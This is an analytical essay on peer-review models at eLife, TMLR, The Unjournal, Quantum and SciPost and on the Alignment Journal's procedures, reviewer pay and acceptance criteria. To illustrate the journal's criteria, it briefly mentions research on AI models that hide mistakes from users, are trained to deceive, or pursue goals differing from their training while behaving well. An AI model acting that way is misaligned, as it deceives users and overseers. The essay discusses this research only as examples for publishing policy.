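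A reader of the announcement argued that most of the important questions in alignment are philosophical and asked whether very speculative philosophy would be welcome. One founder called this a big question and asked for examples of papers the journal should include. Another reader questioned the journal's name because some of the theoretical research in its scope studies AI systems that would be safe for reasons unrelated to sharing human values. If the journal became influential, its definition of alignment could affect which problems people consider part of the field.

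The reply to this worry is that relying on conferences also narrows the field. Carey, who preferred conferences in 2021, admitted that they put some pressure on safety researchers to write more conventional papers. A theoretical journal could offset that pressure by giving researchers a second way to publish, but it would increase the range of work only if employers gave credit for both conference and journal papers. If employers came to treat the journal as the only proper venue for alignment, researchers whose work did not fit it would be worse off. Nobody has measured the range of topics in alignment research closely enough to say which is happening.

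Shimi also responded to the fear that a journal would bring a publish-or-perish culture, in which researchers have to keep producing papers to keep their jobs. Shimi argued that employers and funders create that pressure, and that in 2021 none of the big alignment institutions was explicitly pushing its staff to publish. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that does theoretical work, even kept its research private by default. In Shimi's view, the problem would not arise as long as jobs and grants did not depend on publishing in the journal.

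That reply is hard to reconcile with the argument that a journal would help careers. A journal can help careers only if employers or funders base jobs or grants partly on its decisions, which gives researchers a reason to tailor their work to its editors. Trueblood et al. (2025), in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, likewise acknowledge that the success of new publishing models depends on how they affect academic credit. The evidence on tenure at leading American economics departments shows how large the rewards can become.

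Money could influence a respected journal in other ways. One reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support in the hope of making AI capability tests more prestigious to publish. A founder replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit, but that the journal might consider personal donations from those companies' current or former employees. Online discussion avoids some of these pressures because grants rarely depend on it directly, but it might lose that advantage if funders began using it to choose whom to support.

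The founders warn that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck". They have promised to publish turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. Those figures would show whether the journal was slow or unpopular, but not whether researchers had abandoned projects they thought its editors would reject. Someone would have to ask alignment researchers which projects they had considered but dropped, and why, ideally before the journal had enough prestige to influence the answers.

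## What has been tried instead of accept or reject?

Journals and conferences usually reduce everything the reviewers noticed to one decision. Rejected authors start again elsewhere, and readers of an accepted paper often learn only that it was accepted. Over the past ten years, several venues have changed or dropped that decision, and some now have data on how authors and employers responded.

### eLife publishes whatever it reviews

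In 2023, the biology journal eLife stopped rejecting papers after review. Its editors explain in eLife's *Scientific Publishing* (2026) that they wanted committees to judge scientists by their work instead of by journal names. They also wanted to spare authors from submitting to one lower-ranked journal after another in search of favourable reviewers.

Authors must first post their paper on a preprint server. A senior editor then asks a few reviewing editors whether eLife should review it, and one of them has to agree to take it on. If the paper goes to review, eLife will publish it whatever the reviewers think. It appears on the journal's website as a "reviewed preprint", with the reviewers' reports and a short assessment that grades its significance, from useful to landmark, and the strength of its evidence, from inadequate to exceptional. Authors can then revise the paper and have it graded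 again, and they decide when to declare a final version.

Few authors seem to ignore their reviewers, even when their papers cannot be rejected. In *The eLife Model*, Adamson compared the first and final versions of 2,051 papers and found that only 3.6% had not been revised. The evidence grade rose for 43.8% of the papers and fell for 2.4%. Of the 475 papers whose evidence reviewers first called incomplete, about three quarters improved. These figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Adamson had to leave out 516 papers that had no final version by the end of 2025, and some of those authors may have lost interest in revising. Also, the people who graded the revisions had usually asked for them.

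The significance scale has five grades, but 81% of final versions were graded "important" or "valuable", so readers learn less from the grade than they might expect. The reports are more useful to readers who have time for them.

eLife has also kept a demanding selection stage. In 2025 its editors sent about 35% of submissions to reviewers and turned away the rest, with a median wait of eight days. PLOS ONE, which does reject papers after review, accepts a similar share, so getting into eLife is not obviously easier. Timothy Behrens, eLife's editor-in-chief, describes the change in FQxI's *Rethinking Gatekeeping in Science* as getting rid of peer review as gatekeeping, with "a much softer set of selection criteria". That is a fair description of what reviewers now do, but the editors still decide which papers reach them.

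eLife's *Scientific Publishing* (2024), an earlier editorial, sets out how they choose. Editors ask whether the work is of substantial interest, whether they can find good reviewers for it, and whether the reviews would be valuable to other scientists. The editorial denies that this amounts to picking the best papers, since a controversial paper may be well worth reviewing. But it also admits that reviewers and editors prefer work that interests them. A sound paper on an unfashionable problem could therefore fail at this stage, and its author would get no reports.

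### The loss of eLife's impact factor

In October 2024 Clarivate, the company that calculates impact factors, paused its indexing of new eLife papers. The following month it decided to index some of them again but give the journal no impact factor. According to Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024), the company cited its policy on journals that separate publication from validation by peer review.

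According to HKUST Library's *Changes to eLife's Indexing Status*, Clarivate feared that untrustworthy papers would benefit from appearing in its index, the Web of Science. It therefore limited its indexing to papers whose evidence reviewers had graded "solid" or better, which the library expected to be about 93% of final versions. This cutoff acted as a pass mark, which eLife had designed its scale to avoid.

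Rodgers and Pattinson, two senior members of eLife's staff, published the submission figures. The monthly averages and percentages below follow from them.

| | Feb–Dec 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 5,590 | 6,396 | 2,853 |
| Submissions per month | 508 | 533 | 238 |
| Sent for review | 1,513 | 1,719 | 1,013 |
| Share sent for review | 27.1% | 26.9% | 35.5% |

Submissions stayed fairly steady for nearly two years under the new model, then fell by 55%. Authors seem to have minded losing the impact factor much more than the model itself. The table starts when the model did, so it can't show whether some authors left immediately, although Behrens says there was no big drop.

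Submissions fell by 18% from the UK, 23% from France, 40% from the United States, 75% from Italy and 80% from China. Rodgers and Pattinson attribute the differences to how heavily each country relies on impact factors to evaluate researchers. The figures fit that explanation but don't rule out others.

Employers' official positions were much more encouraging. Times Higher Education's *Universities unfazed by eLife's loss of journal impact factor* (2025) reported that more than 100 institutions and funders still considered eLife papers in hiring, promotion and funding decisions. According to eLife, these were over 95% of those that responded. Yet submissions in 2025 were less than half their earlier level. A university can sincerely promise to read eLife papers while its departments still count impact factors, and Rodgers and Pattinson report that many researchers see such a gap. An author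 choosing a journal has to guess what a future committee, possibly in another country, will do.

The papers that eLife reviewed after the loss received much the same grades as before. Rodgers and Pattinson also argue that weaker submissions fell most in number, citing the larger share that editors sent to review. But editors could equally have become less selective as submissions ran short. The steady grades are evidence against this only if reviewers kept to the same standards.

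eLife has survived financially with help from grants. Its *Annual Report* for 2025 lists £3.83 million in publishing costs, or about £3,800 per reviewed paper, up from about £2,600 in 2024. These costs include considering papers the editors turned away. Authors' fees brought in about £2,200 per reviewed paper. Few journals could have afforded such a change without a funder like Wellcome, the British research charity, which has since promised £2.4 million over three years for eLife's publishing infrastructure.

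### A lower bar, with certificates

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) still accepts or rejects papers, but on narrower grounds. *TMLR is now accepting submissions* (Hadsell, Cho and Larochelle, 2022) introduced it as a companion to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* for short papers of the kind that usually go to conferences. Conference reviewers may reject a sound paper as too modest, and some conferences, including NeurIPS, don't let authors submit a revised version before the decision.

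Authors can submit to TMLR on almost any day of the year. Under its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, an action editor takes charge of the paper within a week and can desk-reject it, for instance because the journal has too few reviewers who understand the subject. Otherwise the action editor recruits at least three reviewers, and the paper becomes public without its authors' names. The reviewers' reports become public once all are in, and authors can respond and revise the paper before the decision. Rejected papers stay online, and their authors can choose whether to reveal their names.

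TMLR reviewers judge whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether at least some of the journal's readers would be interested. The journal's *Acceptance Criteria* tell reviewers who are unsure about interest to assume there is some. Reviewers may not reject a paper for lacking novelty or failing to beat a benchmark. If a claim goes beyond the evidence, the authors can run more experiments or claim less.

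That last option would help with some disputes in alignment. Two reviewers might disagree about whether an experiment on a model deliberately made deceptive applies to ordinary models, but both could accept a paper that claimed only what the experiment measured. This option would help less with a conceptual paper, where the disputed claim may be the entire contribution.

TMLR uses certificates to recognise important papers. An action editor can nominate a very good paper for a Featured certificate, which an editor-in-chief must approve. TMLR compares this certificate to selection for a talk at a leading conference. The Outstanding certificate is equivalent to a best-paper award and needs the approval of all the editors-in-chief. Other certificates are for surveys and reproductions of earlier work.

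The journal published 908 papers in 2024, according to the *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024). It accepted 69% of the papers that reached a decision after review, or 51% if desk rejections and withdrawals count as failures. The report lists 33 Featured certificates, apparently for the same year, which would be fewer than one for every 25 papers published.

The median short paper waited 97 days for a decision, compared with 126 at that year's NeurIPS. The wait would have been 60 to 70 days if everyone had met their deadlines. Much of the delay seems to come after the reviewers submit their reviews. *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?*, an audit of 4,865 papers, found a median of about six and a half weeks between the third review and the decision.

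TMLR's low bar makes it vulnerable to rising submissions, because it can't respond by becoming more selective about importance. It received about 150 submissions a month in 2024. Jessica (2026) reports in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* that by June 2026 it was getting 500 every 19 days, or nearly 800 a month. The journal responded by giving each author a yearly quota. Every submission uses some of it, even one that is desk-rejected, and reviewers and action editors get twice as much. The quota may be a sensible way to save reviewers' time, but it is still a form of selection, because authors have to choose among their own papers before any editor sees them.

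TMLR relies partly on conferences for career credit. In October 2025 it joined a scheme that lets authors present selected papers at NeurIPS or one of two other leading meetings. Alignment researchers have already benefited. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a study of tasks on which AI models do worse when they reason for longer, received both a Featured certificate and the conference presentation certificate in December 2025 (TMLR, 2025). Cho and colleagues also applied to have the journal indexed because some universities do not count papers in unindexed journals, and the database Scopus approved TMLR in January 2025.

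### Reviews without a journal

The Unjournal, a nonprofit founded in 2023, publishes evaluations of papers hosted elsewhere. It focuses on research that could influence charities, funders and governments. Some of that research never appears in a journal, or appears years after someone has acted on it.

At The Unjournal, a team of specialists in each field chooses the work. An evaluation manager then commissions experts to write reports, rate the paper numerically and say what tier of journal it deserves. The authors can respond and the evaluators can adjust their views before the manager writes a summary. The Unjournal aims to pay evaluators about $50 an hour, partly because it has no journal in which to offer them favourable treatment. It makes everything public and gives no pass-or-fail verdict.

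The Unjournal has completed more than 55 of these packages. Its best example of their use is the evaluation of a 2022 analysis of water treatment by the economist Michael Kremer and colleagues. The analysis had strongly influenced the charity evaluator GiveWell's support for over $145 million in water quality grants, but no journal had published it. The Unjournal's evaluators found it useful but raised substantial problems with the statistics and the cost estimates, and Kremer and his colleagues revised it. GiveWell told The Unjournal that the suggestions were useful and that the exercise had strengthened its confidence in water chlorination.

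This is evidence that a funder read the reviews, though it comes from The Unjournal's own fundraising appeal and doesn't show that any grant changed. The organisation has also evaluated a paper relevant to AI safety. Both evaluators rated it highly but noted sampling bias and the difference between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and carrying it out.

The Unjournal's 55 packages in a few years are far fewer than TMLR's 908 papers in one year, partly because The Unjournal pays for reviews. TMLR doesn't pay its reviewers or editors, so they or their employers bear the cost of their time. If three reviewers each spend ten hours on a TMLR paper, their time would cost $1,500 at The Unjournal's rate.

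An author gains little formal credit from an Unjournal rating unless a hiring committee chooses to look at it. The suggested journal tier at least puts the evaluators' opinion in terms the committee understands. Authors can still send the paper to a journal.

### Two physics journals built around preprints

Physicists had been reading each other's preprints on arXiv for decades when a few of them founded *Quantum* and *SciPost Physics* in 2016. They objected mainly to what commercial publishers charged for organising reviews that researchers wrote without pay. Both journals still accept or reject papers.

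*Quantum* is an overlay journal. Authors post a paper on arXiv and submit it from there, editors desk-reject it or send it to reviewers, and the journal's page for an accepted paper links to the arXiv version. The journal charges authors about $700 but readily waives the fee for those who ask. Desk rejections seem to have been enough to protect reviewers from a flood of weak papers. Readers learn that a paper was accepted, and a few papers also come with a short commentary by another researcher.

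*SciPost Physics* charges neither authors nor readers and depends on contributions from universities and funders. It lists submissions publicly while they are under review. The editor in charge invites reviewers, but any other registered researcher with the right expertise can also send in a report. The editor checks each report and posts it, the authors reply in public, and a group of editors votes on the editor's recommendation. To be accepted, a paper must be sound and must also do something like open a new line of research or get past a long-standing obstacle.

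The open call could bring in a specialist the editor has never heard of, which would be valuable in a field as scattered as alignment. But volunteers are likely to favour popular papers, so the editor still has to find reviewers for the others.

### Who still chooses

| Venue | Who chooses what to review | Decision after review | What readers get | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eLife | Editors, by interest and likely reviewers | None | Reports and two grades | Authors and grants |
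| TMLR | Action editors, by scope and basic quality | Accept if sound and of some interest | Reports, and a certificate for some papers | Sponsors |
| The Unjournal | Field specialists, by likely influence on decisions | None | Reports, ratings and a journal tier | Grants |
| *Quantum* | Editors | Accept or reject | Acceptance, and commentary on a few papers | Authors |
| *SciPost Physics* | Editors | Accept or reject | Reports and authors' replies | Universities and funders |

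None of these models is dramatically faster. eLife takes a median of 96 days to publish a reviewed preprint, almost the same as TMLR's 97 days to a decision, and most eLife authors still have revisions to make. Rodgers and Pattinson compare the 96 days with an average of 250 days between a preprint and its publication in a conventional journal. But the conventional article is finished by then, whereas eLife papers took an average of 279 days to reach a final version in the first two years of the new model. Readers get the reviews roughly six months sooner, but authors finish no earlier.

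Venues that kept an accept decision have had less trouble giving authors career credit. *Quantum* and *SciPost Physics* have impact factors, and TMLR papers can lead to a conference presentation. eLife, which dropped the accept decision, gives readers far more information than an ordinary acceptance does, but it lost more than half its submissions when an indexing company objected. A new journal that followed eLife's model would have no impact factor to lose, but it would face the same objection when it applied for one.

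Removing or relaxing the accept decision also makes it more important which papers a journal highlights. Someone with too many papers to read will look for those that eLife has called landmark or that TMLR has featured, and reviewers may be least consistent about those papers, as the NeurIPS committees were in 2021. TMLR's Outstanding certificate partly avoids this problem, because the editors can award it a year or more after publication, once other researchers have tried to use the work.

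## How does the Alignment Journal choose papers, and what research would its rules encourage?

The Alignment Journal still accepts or rejects papers, but it pays reviewers and publishes a guide for readers with each accepted paper. In April 2026, its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, and three co-authors proposed most of its procedures, which they called tentative. The journal later announced its editors, scope and acceptance criteria, and opened to all authors on 22 October. Some of the April proposals were in force by then, and others may still change.

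### Who makes the decisions

Eight senior editors have authority over all scholarly decisions, including who joins or leaves their board. The editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI agent is safe; the philosopher Seth Lazar; and Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who also leads a team at Google DeepMind. A senior editor may handle a submission personally but usually recruits an action editor to run the review. The full board hears appeals and handles other contentious cases.

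The managing editors run operations and draft policies, but defer to the senior editors on scholarly questions. Seven advisers offer strategic advice. They can see the whole editorial process but do not normally handle papers. An adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman may also hear complaints against the editors. Three advisers work for AI companies: Jacob Tsimerman at OpenAI, and Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna at Google DeepMind. An adviser should not hear a complaint about the rejection of a paper that criticises their employer, but another adviser could hear it instead.

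Until the journal adopts a formal system of governance, the senior editors decide editorial policy by consensus. According to the announcement, editorial policy includes acceptance decisions, but action editors lead the review of individual papers, so it is unclear how many papers the whole board will discuss. If the board discussed every paper, unusual papers could be less likely to be accepted. For example, if each of the eight editors independently had a 10% chance of objecting to an unusual paper, the chance that none would object would be 0.9^8, or about 43%. Editors will probably defer to whichever colleague knows the subject best, which would raise the paper's chances but leave the decision largely to one person.

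The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, provided the journal's first year of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added to it, and NTT Research, where Riedel is a senior research scientist, contributed in kind. Principles of Intelligence, the parent organisation of a research fellowship, is the journal's legal and financial host. The founders expect the journal to become an independent nonprofit later.

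### From preprint to publication

Authors must first post their paper under their own names on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, which cover the social sciences, computational complexity, philosophy and psychology. A post on the Alignment Forum does not count. The editors make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server does not allow, which should help authors affected by arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers.

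In the April proposals, the Alignment Journal's founders called it hopeless to hide authors' names from reviewers, now that preprints are common and language models can help readers guess who wrote a paper. That may be true for well-known researchers, but unknown authors are harder to recognise, and the experiment with Vernon Smith's paper suggests that they have the most to lose when reviewers see names.

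An editor then checks the submission against the journal's criteria and can desk-reject it. If the paper passes, the journal lists it on its home page with its abstract and the number of reviewers recruited so far. Any researcher can volunteer to review it, and editors are supposed to judge volunteers by their expertise, like any other candidate. Authors can suggest reviewers, but under the April proposals an editor would typically invite at most one of the people they suggest.

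As at *SciPost Physics*, an open list can bring in specialists the editor does not know, and reviewers who choose a paper may read it more closely. The list may also attract the author's friends and rivals. The founders argue that volunteers are probably less biased than reviewers whom authors suggest. This is plausible, but an author can ask a friend to volunteer, and the editor may not know they are friends. Barring recent co-authors would exclude some of these friends. The founders had not settled on a conflict-of-interest policy in April, and the later announcement of the journal's rules does not include one.

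Because the list is public, anyone can see when a paper went to review but wasn't published. The founders accept that this could deter authors in fields where rejections are normally private, though they say most of the feedback on the idea was positive. In a few years, researchers could also use the list to trace the papers the journal rejected after review and count their citations, as Siler and colleagues did for three medical journals. The list would not include desk-rejected papers.

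In the April plan, reviewers are anonymous during the review and their discussion with the authors is confidential. Reviewers may ask the authors for clarification before writing a first report, which could keep them from criticising a claim the authors never made. The discussion would work like a private forum thread, so an editor wouldn't have to forward each message. The editor would end it once it was no longer worth everyone's time.

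If the journal accepts a paper, it publishes the reviewers' names by default. MacKinlay and colleagues still listed paid, attributed review among the journal's main innovations when submissions opened, so the journal seems to have kept this part of its plan. Reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous, and the founders concede that a reviewer could unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out.

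Naming only the reviewers of accepted papers gives reviewers mixed incentives. They have a reason to reject when in doubt, because readers can see who approved a paper that turns out to be wrong but not who rejected a good one. They also have a reason to accept, because they get public credit only for papers that are published.

| | April 2026 proposals | When submissions opened |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Roughly $500 to $2,000 per review | Payment confirmed, with a bonus for early reports |
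| Review summary | With every accepted paper | Confirmed |
| Public list and volunteer reviewers | Planned | In use |
| Preprint | Encouraged | Required, with exceptions |
| Archival publication | Tentative | In force |
| Reviewers per paper | Undecided | Two for three of the first papers, three for another |
| Criteria for acceptance and desk rejection | Undecided | Published |
| Appeals | Undecided | Heard by all the senior editors |

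The archival rule has an exception for extended versions of conference papers. New theoretical results may be enough of an extension, but adding proofs that the conference version left out is not. The journal leaves the final judgement to individual reviewers, who could decide differently on similar extensions.

### What reviewers would earn

The founders proposed a payment schedule in April as a starting point. A reviewer would get $100 plus $20 per page of the paper, excluding appendices, or double that for an excellent review. The schedule also included $100 for each week the report arrived ahead of a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the review summary.

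A 20-page paper therefore has a base rate of $100 + 20 × $20 = $500. A reviewer who delivers a standard review a week early earns $500 + $100 = $600. A reviewer who delivers an excellent review two weeks early and also writes the summary earns 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500.

The balance between speed and quality depends on the paper's length. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer who spends another week improving an adequate report loses $100, while an "excellent" rating adds $500. The extra week therefore pays only if it raises the chance of that rating by more than 20 percentage points.

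| Length of paper | Standard review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with summary | Extra chance of "excellent" needed to justify a week's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | $300 | $900 | 50 points |
| 20 pages | $600 | $1,500 | 20 points |
| 45 pages | $1,100 | $2,500 | 10 points |

A reviewer of a short paper would therefore do better to submit an adequate report quickly. This incentive could be a mistake in a theoretical field, where a five-page argument may take longer to check than a long description of experiments. Theorists also often put their proofs in appendices, and reviewers would earn nothing extra for checking them under this schedule. The founders expected some of these problems and suggested adjusting the page count for papers with long appendices. They also noticed that editors on a budget would favour short papers, but thought this reasonable because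 long ones take more of a reviewer's time.

The summary bonus gives reviewers a slight incentive to accept papers, because only accepted papers have a summary. If two reviewers are equally likely to write the summary, acceptance is worth an average of $150 to each. This incentive is small compared with the reputational reasons for accepting or rejecting a paper, but the journal could remove it by also paying for a short closing statement on rejected papers.

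Somebody also has to decide which reviews are excellent, and the founders mention editors, authors and fellow reviewers as possible judges. Authors are likely to prefer friendly reports. The risks the founders list include editors overpaying people they know, disputes over ratings, and a suspicion among other academics that researchers are just pocketing philanthropic money. Some people, including many government employees and foreign students on certain visas, cannot take the money. The founders would let them direct it to a charity, but admit that this is a much weaker incentive.

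On opening day, the Alignment Journal confirmed on its home page that it pays reviewers and gives a bonus for early reports. It did not list the amounts, which may have changed from the April figures.

### The trial at ODYSSEY

The founders had already tried a simpler payment scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference organised by ILIAD, the journal's sister project. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the summary, regardless of the paper's length or how soon the report arrived.

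Papers received an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, which came to $850 per paper including the summary. If all the reviews were at least useful, the $300 average means that about half were excellent. With the same mix of reviews, a 20-page paper would cost $2,175 under the April schedule, before any speed bonuses.

The founders were pleased with the summaries and saw little of the conflict they had feared between reviewers and authors over the wording. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer the authors after the conference. This might mean that pay should depend on the whole discussion, not just the first report. But the founders pointed out that the conference deadline could also explain the prompt first reports.

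The trial shows that the scheme is workable and roughly what it costs, but without a group of unpaid reviewers for comparison, it can't show whether paying reviewers improves their work. When the founders described the trial in April, they had not yet sent the payments or surveyed the participants. They also gave no figures on how many people had refused to review, or on whether readers found the summaries useful. The journal could test the effect of the speed bonus by offering it on a random half of its papers and comparing the reports.

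### What a review summary adds

The instructions for ODYSSEY suggested a summary of 150 to 500 words on the paper's contents, strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. Reviewers were told to describe specific weaknesses instead of just calling something weak, and to avoid an overall verdict, so that readers could judge for themselves.

One of the published examples accompanies *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, by Aryeh Brill. The paper presents a mathematical model of a predictor with limited capacity, which it can use for circuits that each serve a single task or for circuits that take more capacity but help with every task. Brill reports in the abstract that general capabilities emerge abruptly once the predictor is large enough. Someone who worries about AI systems suddenly acquiring new abilities might take this as a forecast.

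The reviewer, Rif Saurous, explains in the summary that nothing in the model learns. The equations describe the best way to divide up a given capacity, and leave out the training process, the supply of data and the computing time. Saurous adds that the paper does not explain why so many general circuits appear at the threshold, and that nobody knows which parameter values are realistic. These points help readers see something they could not learn from an acceptance or a score alone, that the paper offers a possible mechanism and is not evidence that real systems will behave this way.

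Summaries can also be frank about work by eminent authors. For a paper by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, who is now one of the journal's advisers, an anonymous reviewer called the main result a fairly straightforward, though useful, extension of known results, which the paper's abstract does not say.

Authors don't have to endorse the summary, but if they object to it and can't get it changed, they can withdraw the paper. The founders expect editors to find a compromise before that happens. The option to withdraw gives authors some bargaining power, especially at a new journal that needs good papers, and the easiest compromise will often be to soften a criticism. An author with an offer from a well-known conference could push harder for changes than a doctoral student who needs the publication.

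The founders considered having editors write the summaries instead of reviewers. An editor might represent the whole discussion more fairly, whereas a reviewer may repeat their own first report. But the editors are unpaid, and reviewers usually study a paper more closely. Other reviewers may sign the summary too. If one declines, readers can't tell whether that reviewer disagreed with it or preferred to stay anonymous.

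### Correctness, insight and value

The journal applies three main criteria, one of which is correctness. A paper's claims must be worthy of belief, and it must state its caveats as prominently as their seriousness warrants, in the abstract if necessary. For example, a paper that experiments on models deliberately trained to deceive might need to say in its abstract that ordinary models may behave differently.

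Insight means advancing a principled understanding of intelligent systems, so better performance on a benchmark alone is not enough. A paper does not have to be strictly new, and the journal welcomes work that translates ideas between fields or brings together existing results.

Under the value criterion, which is less common, a paper should be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. Taken literally, this protects small subfields, because a paper would pass if three specialists should read it before anything else, but not if 300 people would only find it mildly useful. The criterion is hard to apply because reviewers know their own reading lists much better than other people's. TMLR's test is easier, because its reviewers give authors the benefit of the doubt about whether a paper will interest readers.

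In April the founders were considering a modest acceptance bar, with a few awards for the best papers. The value criterion seems stricter, though much depends on how reviewers interpret it. The founders recognised a drawback to awards, since editors would choose the winners and authors would find those choices harder to examine or appeal than a rejection.

Under the journal's statement of scope, a submission should also make a claim that would still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The examples include theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Experiments are welcome if they support or challenge such a claim.

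Editors desk-reject papers that fail these criteria. Common cases are:

- descriptions of what researchers found inside a model, without a formal claim about what such findings can establish
- evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do, without a theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and rely mainly on performance
- attacks and defences that do not engage with theory
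- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

### Five papers under these rules

A theorem is the easiest case. *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents*, which was under review on opening day, examines when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI agent's actions even though none of the reviewers shares the goals of the agent's owner.

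Suppose, for example, that the owner values safety and speed equally, so an action that changes them by *S* and *T* is worth *S* + *T*. One AI reviewer cares about safety but dislikes spending money, and values the action at *S* − *C*, where *C* is the amount spent. Another cares about speed and likes spending, and values it at *T* + *C*. If both approve, neither value is negative, so their sum, *S* + *T*, is not negative and the owner does not lose. The paper proves a general version of this, including for panels that tolerate some disapprovals.

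The result would still hold if every current AI model disappeared, so it passes the deletion test. Reviewers could check the proof, and the experiments with existing models are the kind of supporting evidence the journal wants. Reviewers would probably disagree more about the result's value, since the theorem is useful only if real AI reviewers have goals that offset each other in this way and someone can establish that they do.

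*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, is harder to place. They argue that training may produce a model that pursues its own goal, which could differ from the one its developers trained it for. The problem of matching these goals became known as inner alignment, while outer alignment is the problem of choosing the right goal to train for. The argument does not depend on any particular model, and the paper would clearly count as a conceptual contribution.

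It is less clear whether reviewers would have found the paper precise enough. LessWrong's reference page *Outer Alignment* warns that even experienced researchers often can't tell inner failures from outer ones. A strict reviewer might take that as proof that the concepts are too vague to be proven wrong. A sympathetic one could point to the paper's claim that a model might behave well throughout training while pursuing a different goal, and answer that this claim was definite and that researchers could later look for examples. The paper would probably pass desk review today, but acceptance would then depend on which kind of reviewer the action editor had invited.

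An evaluation of one model's behaviour would usually be ineligible. For example, a finding that a particular AI model hides its mistakes from users in 12% of trials would lose most of its significance once the company replaced the model. Researchers could make the paper eligible by testing a theory on several models, for instance that models hide more mistakes when training has penalised mistakes more heavily. That would be a better study, but it would take longer, and users of the original model would want the 12% figure straight away.

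The rules are in tension here. The journal says it especially welcomes rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems, but it desk-rejects evaluations without a theoretical or conceptual advance. It also seeks papers that are the most valuable thing to read now, and a warning about a model that millions of people use might well qualify, even if nobody will need it in a year.

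The rules are consistent if an empirical study has to bear on a general claim, but an editor still has to decide how much theory is enough. For example, Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave in unrelated conversations. One editor could see this as a general discovery about how training on a narrow task affects a model, while another could see it as a striking but unexplained observation and desk-reject the paper, so the authors would get no reviewer reports.

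The journal does not yet plan to publish replications, so a repeat of an earlier experiment has a poor chance of acceptance. But its scope does include refutations of published results, and together these policies could bias what it publishes. Suppose ten teams repeat an experiment whose finding is true, and each has an 80% chance of confirming it. On average, eight will confirm it and two will fail by chance. If the journal considered only the two failures, its readers would get the wrong impression of the finding. Reviewers could prevent this by asking for more than one failed attempt before they call a result refuted.

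The journal is also unlikely at present to review papers on governance, cognitive science or the security of AI systems. For governance, the boundary depends partly on method, because the journal lists game theory, mechanism design and social choice theory as welcome subjects. A proof about how an AI system should combine the preferences of people who disagree would fit, but a proposal for licensing AI developers would not, even if it were argued just as carefully.

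### Which projects would gain and which would lose

The journal should most improve the chances of publication for projects with few other outlets. These probably include theory about future AI systems and careful philosophical work on agency or values, if the founders are right that conferences undervalue them.

Negative results may gain even more. The journal invites impossibility theorems, counterexamples to claimed guarantees, and attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a reason the authors can explain. Researchers seldom publish failed formalisations because they look like a year's work with no result, and others may then spend a year on the same failed approach. A venue that gave credit for such papers would make the original project less risky. A theorist might take on a project with a 30% chance of success if a well-explained failure also had a fair chance of publication.

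Projects that already suit conferences lose little, since someone who builds benchmarks or tests attacks on language models can keep submitting to NeurIPS. Work that both conferences and the journal treat as marginal, such as replications and exploratory philosophy, is worse off. Its chances of publication stay the same while those of competing projects improve.

Descriptive interpretability is a difficult case because researchers who look inside a network often find something before anyone has a theory of it. The journal's desk-rejection list would probably exclude much of what Distill published. The rule is reasonable, since a vivid description of one network can suggest a general lesson that nobody has established. But without a catalogue of observations to explain, theorists may build theories of things that don't happen. This risk matters only if descriptive work loses its other outlets,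 and conferences and company blogs currently publish plenty of it.

The rules could also change how people write up the same research. Requiring a theoretical contribution gives experimentalists a reason to add a formal framework whether or not it explains anything, much as rewarding benchmark scores encourages small gains on benchmarks. Reviewers can guard against this by asking whether any possible result of the experiment would have surprised someone who believed the theory, because a theory that fits every result adds nothing.

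### What the founders told their critics

The founders discussed several of these choices below their first announcement, *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*. When asked about very speculative philosophy, one founder gave two reasons for caution: a journal needs a good editor for a subject to review it well, and even a slight appearance of softness could harm a new technical journal's reputation early on if it also publishes work with less objective standards. The founder suggested that separate sections for mathematical, empirical and philosophical papers might help, but thought them hard to get right at a young journal.

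The reputational argument is understandable, but it resembles the preference for precision that Akerlof criticised in economics. The founder saw this danger too, and said a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless. The published scope partly addresses the critic's concern, since it includes moral philosophy and decision theory. But it probably still excludes the philosophy the critic most wanted, in which the author makes progress on a question without yet having a clear position.

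A founder thought replications less important in AI than in the physical sciences, but said the journal would publish them if the editorial board saw a strong case. Another reader asked whether the journal would accept experiments based on their design, before anyone knew the results. Mahoney proposed something similar in 1977. A founder gave the idea low priority, arguing that theoretical work is less exposed to publication bias than experimental psychology.

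That answer covers theorems but not the studies of misalignment that the journal now says it wants. In the same discussion, a participant recalled complaints that AI researchers report their successes selectively and that safety researchers pick out the most alarming failures. Someone replied that selective reporting is a problem but that compulsory registration of experiments would be cumbersome for exploratory work. Requiring registration at only one journal would also achieve little, since authors could submit their unregistered experiments elsewhere. The journal could still offer optional registration for studies that test a specific prediction.

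Riedel thought that accepting money from an AI company would require a disclosure on every paper by one of the company's employees and strict rules about who could review it, and that readers would still be suspicious. Riedel was not worried about having to depend on such money, because a successful journal would attract many funders and the question would not matter for an unsuccessful one.

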